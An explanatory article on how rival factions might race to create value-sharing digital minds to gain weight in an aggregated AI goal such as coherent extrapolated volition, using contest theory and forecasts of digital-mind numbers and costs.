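# Population races between factions when newly created minds count toward an AI's goals

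## What does it mean for a newly created mind to count toward an AI's goals?

In a population race, each of several groups adds members because its rivals do. Such races can start wherever a group's influence depends on its size. Some proposals would have a very powerful AI pursue the combined wishes of a whole population. If that population includes minds created later, any group able to make minds that share its values can gain influence over the AI by making more of them, and other groups can respond by doing the same.

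An *aggregated value target* is a goal for an AI that combines the values of many individuals. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and reasoned better. He has since grown more cautious about the idea. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page he edited that was last updated in August 2023, presents CEV as too complicated for a first attempt at superintelligent AI. It might suit a second AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger.

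### How CEV works

The word "extrapolated" refers to the difference between what people ask for and what they would ask for under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out, from a detailed model of their mind, what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who does not hate, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

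"Coherent" means that the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Nearly everyone, on reflection, might want to stop a runaway AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings however long they reflected. In that case, according to Arbital, the AI should stop the runaway AI but not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky stressed that coherence differs from a majority vote. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. But coherence also rises as more humans actively agree and falls as more disagree, so a group that doubled in size without losing conviction would gain influence. He gave no formula, so it is unclear how much. He also wanted it to be easier to block an outcome than to bring one about, so extra supporters would help a faction more if it wanted to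 prevent something. By the time he finished the paper, he had moved these rules from the core of the proposal to a list of features that humanity might or might not choose to adopt. How an AI should combine wishes, and whether some method would give a faction no extra influence for extra members, are separate questions.

### Whose wishes go in

The *extrapolation base* is the set of individuals whose idealised wishes the AI combines. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret takes from the researcher Seth Baum a list of decisions that designers cannot leave to the AI: whose views to include, how to identify those views, and how to combine them into one. Leaving the first decision to the AI would be circular, because an AI that is supposed to do what a population wants cannot ask that population who belongs to it until it has some population to ask.

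Yudkowsky chose to count "humanity's billions as they exist today". This choice need not be permanent, because CEV was meant as a starting procedure that could rewrite or replace itself once it had worked out what people wanted. In the next round, a majority of extrapolated humans could decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a selfish 80% might also vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Whoever holds a majority at the start may therefore control who is admitted later, so the sizes of the starting groups matter more than they would if the decision were made only once.

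The fullest defence of "existing humans" is on Arbital, and much of it is about avoiding conflict. CEV aims partly to give people no reason to fight over the AI's goals. Alice cannot expect Carol and Dennis to support a plan that extrapolates only Alice, and the same is true for Bob. They can all accept a plan that includes everyone before they know the result. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without much negotiation. It includes infants, uncontacted tribes and people in cryonic storage whom medicine could still revive, although none of them can take part in the argument. They will be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object if they were excluded, and every exception would blur the boundary.

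The other main reason is that the humans in a narrow base can widen it. If they would on reflection want to give a vote to mammals, or to the dead physicist Leo Szilard, their extrapolated selves can arrange it. Including mammals from the beginning would be riskier, because extrapolated animals might have terrible preferences and outvote the humans. A further, political reason is that the dead, animals and distant aliens cannot withdraw their support from the project.

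Neither text settles what to do about newly created people. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky treated future generations as beneficiaries. He valued the trillions or more people who might one day live, but thought that some key decisions rightfully belonged to the six billion then alive. He treated artificial minds as possible victims, describing a selfish majority that lets people create sentient beings on their own computers and torture them. He also discussed whether a very detailed simulation of a person would itself be a person. He did not say whether someone born, copied or built after 2004 would have a place in the base, or what date "today" refers to. The Arbital page covers mammals, aliens, the dead and the powerless, but not minds that people might make before the AI starts.

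The published reasons give mixed guidance on whether to count newly created minds. Before it is created, a possible mind is like Szilard, absent and unable to complain. Afterwards it is more like an infant, because it will live in the future that the AI shapes and its makers may take offence if the designers ignore it. Creating a mind therefore weakens the case for leaving it out, which is a problem for a rule meant to prevent fights.

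In a comment below the Arbital text, a reader questions the boundary by imagining five people who each prefer a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for everyone now living, and Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence. Dennis would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. The commenter argues that none of these rules stands out enough to end the dispute, and that an equal vote would take influence away from researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. If that is right, people could not be sure in advance which rule the designers would adopt. Moret objects to the same boundary on moral grounds, arguing that it excludes animals and future digital minds without justification.

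### Open, closed and capped rules

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware and might have interests of its own. It could be a copy of a human mind or a new design. A *faction* is a group with shared values that can act together and pay to create minds. The *weight* of an individual or a faction is how much it counts in the combined target. Children could also add to a faction's weight, but digital minds make the problem more serious because anyone with the hardware could copy an adult mind along with its values.

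Membership rules differ in how they treat new minds. Under an *open rule*, every qualifying mind counts, no matter who created it or when. A *closed rule* fixes who counts at a set date. A *capped rule* admits later minds but limits their number or total weight.

In a hypothetical example, ten founders split into a faction of six and a faction of four. Every member has equal weight, and the faction with more total weight decides the AI's goal. The smaller faction then creates five minds that share its values, while the larger one creates none.

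| Rule | Larger faction | Smaller faction |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: founders only | 6 members, 60% of the weight | 4 members, 40% |
| Capped: at most 2 newcomers count | 6 members, 50% | 6 members, 50% |
| Capped: newcomers together get at most 10% of the weight | 6 members, 54% | 9 members, 46% |
| Open | 6 members, 40% | 9 members, 60% |

Under the open rule, the smaller faction wins 9 to 6 even though nobody has changed their mind. The larger faction could retake the lead, 10 to 9, by adding four minds, which would give its rival a reason to add more. The two caps give different results, so anyone setting a cap has to specify what it limits. CEV would make all of these totals less decisive, because it takes strength of feeling into account and does not simply let the side with the higher total decide.

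### Voting-clones

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that, without some adjustment, ordinary democratic principles would give political control to whichever digital minds multiplied into a large majority, including control over taxes, transfers and property. The paper compares this to a world where people could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves. Societies would probably amend their constitutions so that political contests did not depend on who was willing and able to afford "the largest number of voting-clones". One possible amendment would make creators share their own voting power with their copies, so a person with one vote and 99 duplicates would share that one vote with all of them. If such limits would be acceptable for humans who could copy themselves, the paper argues, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

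In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims first drafted in 2020, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that, to reduce the incentive for illegal mass-replication, the resulting copies might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, even if their moral status is the same.

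Much of the argument depends on the word "reliably". A faction gains nothing from minds that later turn against it, and CEV sets a stricter test than an election because it counts what the new minds would want after learning more and thinking longer. Exact copies of a faction's members should pass, since the same extrapolation would presumably lead them to want much the same things. They must also want the same outcome. A thousand copies of a man who wants one religion to prevail would form a bloc, but if he wants to rule in person, the copies would be rivals. Bostrom and Shulman make a related point about AIs, that copying one whose goals do not refer to itself yields a population of identically motivated agents.

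Writers on internet forums had raised the problem for CEV itself a decade earlier. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a post by the cryptographer Wei Dai, to 3 June 2010. The usual example in these debates is a villain who uploads his mind and makes a trillion slightly different copies just before the extrapolation begins. With equal weights and 8 billion other people in the base, he and his copies would hold more than 99% of the total weight. In *Ideas wanted*, the Future of Humanity Institute also asked forum readers what should happen to "one person, one vote" when one person can be copied repeatedly.

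The problem is harder to solve for an aggregated value target than for an electorate. Elections recur, so a legislature that notices a flood of clones can change the law before the next one, whereas an AI's designers might set its goal only once.

### The order of events

A population race over an AI's goals would run through three stages:

1. **Rule.** The designers choose a membership rule, or people come to expect one.
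2. **Creation.** Factions decide how many minds to make, and make them.
3. **Fixing.** The designers fix the target by settling who is in the base and combining those individuals' values.

The creation stage can begin before any designer has announced anything. A faction may start making minds because it thinks an open rule is likely, or because it fears its rivals think so.

Where a closed rule's date falls in this sequence matters as much as having a date. If it falls before the creation stage, new minds add nothing to a faction's weight. If it falls at the moment of fixing, every qualifying mind that exists by then counts, so factions can gain weight by creating more minds during the creation stage, just as they could under an open rule. "Existing humans" could mean the humans alive when the designers announce the rule or those alive when the AI starts, and in both cases someone would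 have to decide whether a digital copy of a human is a human. CEV's original members could also admit others, so a faction could go on creating minds after the date in the hope that those members will later vote the new minds in.

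## Why would factions race to create minds, and how much would they waste?

During the creation stage, each faction decides how many minds to make. Under an open rule, more minds give a faction more weight, but they cost money, and every mind a rival adds dilutes everyone else's weight. Economists call this a *contest*, a game in which players spend resources to win a larger share of a prize. Their usual examples are lobbying, lawsuits and patent races. *Easter Island's Collapse* (de la Croix and Dottori, 2007) treats population this way, modelling two clans that have more children to gain bargaining power over a shared crop. Applying the idea to minds that count toward an AI's goals appears to be new, and the figures for factions below are illustrations, not forecasts.

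### The contest

Suppose there are n factions, each with m founding members, and every member has equal weight. A faction can add x minds that share its values, at a cost of c each. This cost covers making a mind and running it until the designers fix the target, minus anything the mind earns in the meantime. The faction's share of the target is its share of all minds:

share = (m + x) / (total minds in all factions)

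V is what it would be worth to a faction to have the whole target follow its values rather than none of it, measured in the same units as c. The faction's payoff is then:

payoff = V × share − c × x

This treats half of the weight as worth half of V, which could be true in two situations. The AI might work out a compromise in which a faction with 30% of the weight gets 30% of what it wants. Or it might adopt one faction's values outright, giving the faction with 30% of the weight a 30% chance of being chosen. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* allows both readings. A faction that cares only about the average result would behave the same way in either case.

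The share formula is a version of one that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. In most applications it is a convenient guess, because nobody knows whether a firm that does 30% of the lobbying has a 30% chance of getting its way. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived formulas of this type from axioms. The main one is that if a player drops out, the relative chances of the remaining players stay the same. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, extended this work to players who start with an advantage, as founding members do here. At least when there are three or more players, the exact formula above follows from the dropout condition and two others: extra effort increases a player's share, and shifting effort between two players does not affect anyone else.

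An open rule that gives every mind equal weight meets these conditions automatically. So if the AI adds up equal weights, the formula is more secure here than for lobbying.

### How far a race would go

A faction gains from adding minds as long as the next one brings in more than it costs. When the numbers are large, one more mind increases a faction's share by about the number of its rivals' minds divided by the square of the total. The faction therefore stops when:

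V × (rivals' minds) / (total minds)² = c

If the factions are identical, they all stop at the same size. The total is then n(m + x), of which a faction's rivals have (n − 1)(m + x). Substituting these into the stopping condition gives:

m + x = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

This is an equilibrium, meaning no faction could do better by changing only its own number. Corchón derives the same expression for contests without founders and proves it is the only equilibrium.

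Founders count toward the total on the left, so they reduce the number of minds a faction has to buy. If there are enough founders, even the first new mind is not worth its cost. No race starts unless V/c is greater than n²m/(n − 1). With two factions, V must exceed the cost of creating twice as many minds as there are founders in the world. With ten factions, it must exceed the cost of creating about 1.11 times as many.

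Once creating a mind takes far fewer resources than that, founders hardly matter. The factions together spend about (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, V, competing for it, a fraction economists call *dissipation*. Two factions would dissipate half of V and ten would dissipate 90%, but each faction would still end up with the same 1/n share it started with.

Cheaper minds would not reduce this waste, because if c fell by half, each faction would make twice as many minds and spend the same amount. Doubling the prize V would also double the spending, so the fraction wasted would not change. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that this holds for Tullock's contest when costs are proportional to effort, and describes a different contest, with many winners and steeply rising costs, in which dissipation grows with the prize. If a faction's costs grew with the square of the number of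 minds it made, perhaps because hardware became scarce, dissipation in the model would be half as high, at (n − 1)/2n.

The result also depends on how strongly influence responds to a faction's size. If influence grew only with the square root of size, dissipation would again be cut in half under Corchón's general formula. If the largest faction decided everything, as in the earlier example with ten founders, dissipation would be higher. Two equal factions would then have to be unpredictable, because a rival who knew a faction's number could beat it by one mind. In equilibrium, each picks a budget at random, with every amount between zero and V equally likely. A budget of 0.3V then wins 30% of the time, so it returns 0.3V on average, which equals the amount spent. The same is true of every other amount up to V, so neither faction can improve on this strategy. Each spends V/2 on average, so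 together they spend an average of V and dissipate the entire prize.

### Two factions of four billion

Suppose the world consists of two factions, A and B, with 4 billion members each, and complete control of the target is worth as much to each faction as the cost of making a trillion minds (V/c = 10¹²). If a mind cost $1,000, V would be $1 quadrillion. A race starts if V/c is above 16 billion, so this example is far past the threshold.

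| What the factions do | New minds, A | New minds, B | Payoff, A | Payoff, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 | 0.50V | 0.50V |
| A refrains, B makes its best reply | 0 | 55 billion | 0.06V | 0.88V |
| A refrains, B races at full scale | 0 | 246 billion | 0.02V | 0.74V |
| Both race | 246 billion | 246 billion | 0.25V | 0.25V |

The factions have equal shares in both the first row and the last, but in the last row each has spent about a quarter of V. Corchón observes that identical players in a contest would all be better off if someone banned it, because they are all spending just to keep the same chances.

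This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. If B refrains, A gets 0.74V from making 246 billion minds and 0.50V from refraining. If B makes 246 billion, A gets 0.25V from doing the same and 0.02V from refraining. A would gain by making minds even if it were sure that B would not, so the race can start without mutual fear.

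The race could also build up gradually if the factions took turns, each choosing the best population for itself given the other's current size. A would grow from 4 billion to 59 billion, B would respond by growing to 184 billion, then A would grow to 245 billion and B to 250 billion. After that, they would have almost no reason to keep growing.

However, a faction would not always match its rival's size. In this example, the number of minds that is best for A rises until B reaches 250 billion, and then falls. If B somehow made 600 billion, A would do best to stop at about 175 billion, because any more minds would be too diluted to be worth creating.

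More factions would make the outcome worse for each of them. If the same 8 billion people were split into ten equal factions, each faction would expand to 90 billion minds, for 900 billion in total. Each would receive about 0.01V, compared with 0.10V if none had expanded.

### When factions can see each other's progress

So far, each faction has chosen its number without knowing the others' final choices. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) studies contests in which players move in order and later players can see how much earlier ones have spent. Moving in order makes no difference with two identical players, but it raises total spending with three or more. Early players spend extra to discourage later ones, who cut back by less than the early players added.

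By Hinnosaar's method, three factions that move in order, with founders too few to matter, dissipate 79% of the prize, compared with 67% when they move simultaneously. The first faction gets the largest share, about 46%, and the last gets 21%. But the first faction's payoff is only 0.096V, less than the 0.111V each faction would get if none could see the others' moves. The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Hinnosaar found that five players moving in order spend more in total than 24 moving simultaneously, who dissipate 96% of the prize.

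This result suggests that a public register of new minds could make a race more wasteful, at least if no agreement limited the numbers. Enforcing such an agreement would probably require some kind of register. The result depends on each player moving only once, whereas factions could keep adding minds until the designers fixed the target.

A series of separate battles can instead reduce the waste. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests such as a tug-of-war or a best-of-seven series. Players who fall behind often become discouraged and reduce their efforts, which prevents full dissipation even if the series can go on forever. But the paper also describes a contest in which a volatile environment keeps the players motivated and dissipation is almost complete. This could be relevant to a procedure like CEV, which might revise its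 own membership in several rounds. A faction that lost the early rounds might give up unless it thought conditions could still change in its favour.

### Factions with different numbers of founders

Real factions would not start out equal. In *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, Yu (2026) analysed almost the same game for music streaming. Under a pro-rata rule, a platform such as Spotify pays artists according to their share of all streams, so an artist can earn more by buying fake ones. Michael Smith was arrested after uploading AI-generated songs and using thousands of bot accounts to play them. Real streams correspond to founders here, and fake streams to new minds.

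Yu found that nobody cheats if fake streams bring in too little for their cost. As fake streams become more profitable, the artists with the fewest real streams start cheating first. They have the most to gain because a fake stream takes revenue from other artists, who earn nearly all of it. Everyone who cheats ends up with the same combined number of real and fake streams. The total stays bounded because each additional stream makes all streams less valuable.

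A race could therefore eliminate a founding majority. Suppose one faction has 6 billion founders and the other has 2 billion. The smaller faction starts making minds once V/c is above about 11 billion, and the larger one joins in above 24 billion. If V/c is a trillion, both expand to 250 billion minds, which turns a 75% majority into an even split. The larger faction's payoff falls from 0.75V to 0.26V. The smaller faction's payoff stays at about 0.25V, because its extra weight is worth only slightly more than the cost of the minds it made.

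If the smaller faction started with 1 billion of the 8 billion founders, its payoff would double, from 0.125V to 0.25V. So the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for everyone. When creating minds takes few resources and all n factions race, a faction gains if it started with less than about 1/n² of the founders, which is a quarter for two factions and 1% for ten. Yu reaches the equivalent conclusion about streaming, where fraud can increase the income of the worst-off artist. Small factions that have the resources to race would therefore have a reason to oppose rules against racing.

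### Factions with different costs

One faction might also be able to make minds more cheaply than another. It might have better hardware or cheaper energy, or be satisfied with the simplest kind of mind that qualifies. Suppose there are two factions, with too few founders to matter, and that a mind costs cᵢ for faction i and cⱼ for faction j. Their stopping conditions are:

V × (j's minds) / (total minds)² = cᵢ

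V × (i's minds) / (total minds)² = cⱼ

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that faction i makes cⱼ/cᵢ times as many minds as faction j, so i's share is cⱼ/(cᵢ + cⱼ). Each faction spends its number of minds times its cost per mind, which equals V × (i's share) × (j's share) for both. Subtracting this from V × (i's share) leaves faction i with a payoff of V × (i's share)².

| Cost of a mind for j, relative to i | Shares, i and j | Total spending | Payoffs, i and j |
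|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% and 50% | 0.50V | 0.25V and 0.25V |
| 3 times as high | 75% and 25% | 0.38V | 0.56V and 0.06V |
| 9 times as high | 90% and 10% | 0.18V | 0.81V and 0.01V |

Factions waste less money when their costs are unequal, because the one with higher costs makes few minds and its rival does not need many to stay ahead. But the results are much more lopsided. A faction whose minds cost less than about 41% of what its rival pays would prefer the race to an even split without one. Corchón gives the corresponding condition for players who value the prize differently.

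When there are many factions, even a small disadvantage can keep one out of the race. Corchón shows that players who need more resources to compete may not compete at all. If ten factions need the same resources to make a mind, an eleventh that needs over about 11% more should not make any. Its only members would then be its founders, and the other factions' new minds would reduce their weight to almost nothing. The race therefore favours whichever values take the fewest resources to put into a qualifying mind, regardless of how many people held them at the start.

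### From headcount to wealth

All these calculations assume that factions can afford what they want to buy. In the example with 4 billion founders on each side, at $1,000 per mind, each faction would spend $246 trillion, or about two years of the world's present economic output. *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) studies Tullock's game with limited budgets.

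Identical factions would each want to spend a quarter of V if there are two of them, or 9% of V if there are ten, so the limit matters if each has less wealth than that. This may well be the more realistic case, because V includes everything that a very powerful AI could do for a faction in the future, which could be worth far more than anything the faction owns today. Unless someone lent them money against that future, the factions would run out before reaching the equilibrium. They might then spend everything they had, even if it was only a tiny fraction of V.

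How much a race wastes depends on what else the factions could have done with the money. If it could have reduced poverty or prevented accidents with the AI, the loss could be serious. But some factions might think their present wealth will hardly matter once the AI is running. If a faction has no other use for its resources, it loses nothing by spending them all on creating minds, and should do so. Two factions of equal size and wealth that both did this would each keep half of the target and lose nothing they cared about, so they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

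If factions have unequal wealth, however, their shares would change. A faction with m founders that spends all its wealth W on minds costing c each ends up with m + W/c minds. As c falls, W/c grows and m stays the same. Suppose faction A has 7 billion founders and can afford 100 billion minds, while faction B has 1 billion founders and can afford 300 billion. Before the race, A has 88% of the weight. Afterwards it has 107 billion minds out of 408 billion, or 26%, which is close to its 25% share of the wealth.

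A rule that gives every mind equal weight can therefore turn into one that weights factions by wealth. The number of founders in a faction stops mattering once the average founder could pay for many new minds. If the cost of a mind also differs between factions, their weights are proportional to wealth divided by that cost. In the dispute over membership rules below the Arbital text, the rich Carol asked for weight in proportion to present influence. An open rule could give her something close to that without her having to persuade anyone.

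### Would factions really behave this way?

The model treats each faction as a single decision-maker, but most large groups struggle to get members to contribute to something that benefits all of them. Corchón reviews contests between groups whose members contribute voluntarily. If costs are proportional to effort, a group's total spending depends on how much the prize is worth to an individual member, not on the number of members. In the example with 4 billion founders per faction, suppose that V is the sum of what victory is worth to each member. One person's stake would then equal the cost of only 250 minds. It would have to exceed the cost of 16 billion minds before that person would create even one, so nobody would create any.

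A race therefore requires someone who can make others contribute, such as a government, or someone with an enormous personal stake and the money to act on it. So ordinary people are less likely to start one spontaneously, and the new minds would probably reflect the values of whoever was organised or rich enough to make them.

Another assumption is that factions always want more and value the last 10% of the target as much as the first 10%. Many people's wishes might be easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving humans 0.01% and leaving the rest to digital minds that can benefit from it very efficiently. They suggest that the second option might be more than 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human perspective, because advanced technology could create astronomical wealth.

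Suppose a faction's share of the target determines its share of future resources, and 0.01% of those resources gives it 90% of what it wants. Adding more weight can then gain it at most another 0.1V. If both factions in the main example were like this, and the remaining value was spread evenly over the remaining weight, each would make about 21 billion new minds instead of 246 billion, and together they would dissipate about 4% of V instead of 49%. If only 1% of V was left to compete for, there would be no race. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, likewise find that dissipation depends heavily on how quickly the players' interest in a larger prize declines.

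Other factions might have no such limit. For a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, twice the resources could be about twice as good. If such a faction competed against an easily satisfied one and cared ten times as much about additional weight, it would end up with 91% of the target. The easily satisfied faction would get the other 9%, which would still give it about 90% of everything it wanted. Together, the two would spend less than a tenth of V.

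The model also assumes that creating a mind uses resources and has no value in itself. Some factions would disagree, because many moral views hold that creating good lives is valuable in itself. Shulman and Bostrom note that people with such views would find it immensely attractive to fill the future with minds that benefit greatly from few resources. People with "person-affecting" views would regard the same minds as a waste of hardware, since they see no moral reason to create someone just because that person's life would be good.

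To include the first kind of view, suppose a faction values each mind it creates at b, apart from any weight the mind brings. Each mind then has a net cost of c − b. If b is half of c, the faction makes twice as many minds and spends twice as much money, but half the money pays for lives it wanted anyway, so by its own standards it wastes no more than before. If b is greater than c, it would make as many minds as it could afford even without rivals.

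A race could even be good for factions that value all new lives equally, including those their rivals create. Without a race, each faction might wait for the others to create new minds, but competition for weight would give them all a reason to contribute. If founders are few, all n factions would be better off racing as long as b is greater than c/n. With two factions, a new life would have to be worth more than half its cost. Poor lives would be less likely to meet this condition, and a faction that mainly wanted weight would have little reason to spend more on each mind than the mind needs to count.

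## Could factions really create minds fast enough, and would they expect them to count?

The contest model lets a faction buy any number of loyal minds at a fixed price and assumes that all of them will count. In practice, a race requires that qualifying minds are possible, that copying them is cheap and quick, and that they keep their makers' values. Factions also need time to make them before the designers fix the target, and must think the new minds have a good enough chance of counting.

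### Can qualifying minds exist?

This depends on what the membership rule requires. It might require consciousness, or only the outward signs of a mind.

The most detailed forecasts about conscious machines come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and covered only those with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one, with a 20% chance of this happening by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn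 that people who take digital minds seriously were probably more likely to take part, so a broader group of experts might give lower figures.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) are more sceptical. In *The Rights Monster*, they argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious AI system might not be a person, because personhood requires a single subject that persists over time, and the most advanced systems increasingly resemble swarms.

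A rule based on outward signs would admit minds much sooner. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) identifies digital minds by five observable traits rather than by consciousness: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system can qualify without having all five. Virtual friends score high, and Shiller thinks building them requires no clear technological advance. Virtual employees and researchers score much lower because they may have no lasting goals or personality of their own. CEV needs wishes to extrapolate, so a faction's chatbot companions might add a lot to its weight even if the AI systems that do the most work add nothing.

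Either kind of rule would also need a way to count minds. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable criterion for telling digital minds apart, so they left it to participants. Designers who gave every mind equal weight would have to choose a criterion themselves, and each faction would have a reason to argue for the one that gave it the highest count.

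### How many could factions make?

Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. To estimate demand, Shiller lists possible uses, such as companions, assistants, researchers, robots and game characters, and projects how many customers each will have and how quickly they will adopt it. To estimate supply, Shiller projects the world's total computing capacity on AI chips, assumes that some fraction will run digital minds, and divides that amount by the computing power each mind needs.

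| Year | Median estimate from demand | Moderate estimate from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 1.7 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 2.2 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 2.3 billion |

The estimates from computing power assume that only 0.01% of capacity runs digital minds, and that each mind needs about as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. Even this small fraction could run more minds than the median estimate of demand, so Shiller concludes that demand is the main limit, since people want only so many friends and secretaries. But the estimates are very uncertain, and adding up the high-end estimates for every use gives 91 billion minds by 2050.

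Caviola and Saad's participants expected faster growth. They were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median participant expected the total welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of 1,000 humans within one year, 1 million within two, 1 billion within five and 1 trillion within ten. A few expected this growth to take centuries or never happen.

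Shiller forecasts the number of individuals that behave like minds, while the survey's participants forecast the combined welfare capacity of conscious ones, so a few minds with enormous capacities could account for much of the survey's total. The survey's growth figures also apply only if the first mind arrives by 2040, which the median participant thought less likely than not. Shiller and some participants also disagree about what would drive growth. Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds to serve existing human needs, and leaves out minds that reproduce themselves. Some participants expected AI to speed up economic growth and chip production, or digital minds to copy themselves.

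They also disagree about what limits the numbers. Participants discussed weak demand, but Caviola and Saad, summarizing their comments, presume that computing power is the bottleneck. One participant suggested that this limit might not last long. If a digital mind needs as much computing power as a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a trillion of them would need 10²⁷, which might be available by the time the first one exists. Shiller's moderate scenario reaches only about a thirtieth of that by 2050, but the participant was counting "effective" computing power, which also grows when programmers find ways to do the same work with fewer operations.

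Shiller's limit would disappear in a population race, because a faction that wants influence needs more minds than its rivals have, while someone who wants a companion may be satisfied with one. Computing power would then become the constraint, and the number of possible minds would depend on how much computing power each one needs. As an illustration, the next table divides all the computing capacity in Shiller's moderate scenario first by what a human brain needs and then by what the small language model needs.

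| Year | Minds that each need as much as a human brain | Minds that each need as much as a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 9 billion |
| 2030 | 616 million | 440 billion |
| 2035 | 7.5 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| 2050 | 33 billion | 23 trillion |

If each mind needed as much computing power as a brain, using every AI chip in 2030 would add less than 8% to the present human population, and the earlier example, in which two factions created 492 billion minds between them, would be impossible even in 2050. If a small language model were enough, the same race would take about 9% of the world's capacity in 2035. Factions could not take over every chip, but Shiller notes that AI might speed up hardware progress beyond these projections.

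The cost varies just as widely. Shiller's figures for 2025 are about $100 billion spent on leading AI chips and a combined capacity of 1.3 × 10²² operations per second, which works out to about $7,700 of hardware for a mind the size of a human brain. If the chips last five years, run at full capacity and use electricity at Shiller's price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that mind would cost about $2,000 a year, and one the size of the small language model would cost about $3. In the example with 4 billion founders on each side, a one-year race using brain-sized minds would start if control of the target were worth more than $32 trillion to each faction. With the smaller minds, the threshold would be about $45 billion. A very powerful AI could easily be worth more than either amount, so the supply of chips seems a bigger obstacle than the price of a mind. Prices would also rise if factions competed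 for the same chips.

The rule might not require minds to be running. Arbital's version of the base includes people in cryonic storage, and a paused digital mind is similar. If paused minds counted, a faction would need only storage space, and could claim a trillion members by copying one file a trillion times. Designers could require minds to run for a minimum time, but they would also have to specify a speed.

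### Would the new minds stay loyal?

Suppose that only a fraction r of the minds a faction creates still share its values after extrapolation, and the rest add weight to nobody. The faction then has to create 1/r minds to get one loyal member, so its effective cost is c/r. Substituting this into the contest model raises the threshold at which a race starts:

V/c > n²m / ((n − 1)r)

Above this threshold, the number of minds each faction creates, including the disloyal ones, is:

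x = (n − 1)V / (n²c) − m/r

With few founders, the last term hardly matters, so the factions create almost as many minds and spend almost as much as they would if every mind were loyal. This is because they are competing over shares, and disloyalty reduces what each side gets for its money equally. The table shows this for the two factions with 4 billion founders each and V/c of a trillion.

| Fraction loyal (r) | New minds per faction | Loyal new minds per faction | Combined spending |
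|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 246 billion | 246 billion | 0.49V |
| 50% | 242 billion | 121 billion | 0.48V |
| 10% | 210 billion | 21 billion | 0.42V |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the race stops only if fewer than 1.6% of new minds are loyal.

The calculation assumes that some minds in each batch stay loyal and others do not. But if a faction copies a single mind, the copies will probably all reach the same conclusions, so r is better understood as the chance that the whole batch is loyal. If each faction's batch has an independent 50% chance of being loyal, each faction would create about 71 billion minds instead of 242 billion, because a large batch helps most when both batches are loyal, which happens only a quarter of the time. Factions unsure of their methods might therefore race much less, or might create several different kinds of mind to spread the risk.

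Disloyal minds might also count for values of their own. If 10% of new minds counted this way and new minds vastly outnumbered founders, about 10% of the target would go to values that neither faction chose.

There is little direct evidence about r. Exact copies of a faction's members should be the most reliable, but the survey's participants thought that the first digital minds would most likely be machine-learning systems, so the minds whose values are easiest to predict may arrive later. Participants held this view even though they considered brain simulations more likely to be capable of experience in principle. Developers can train an AI system to express a faction's views, but this does not show what the system would want after learning more and thinking longer. Companies already train systems to avoid claiming that they are conscious, and some participants thought that this might lead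 conscious systems to deny their own experiences. If training can make a mind misreport its experiences, a faction might have trouble checking its minds' values by asking them.

### Would there be enough time?

The available time runs from the creation of the first qualifying mind to when the designers fix the target. If only conscious minds qualify, that time may be short. The median participant in the survey put the chance that digital minds would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI) at only 27.5%, where AGI means AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable work. Designers might fix the goal of a very powerful AI soon after AGI arrives, before anyone has made a qualifying mind. But they might first build a more limited AI to deal with immediate dangers, as Arbital suggests, which would leave more time.

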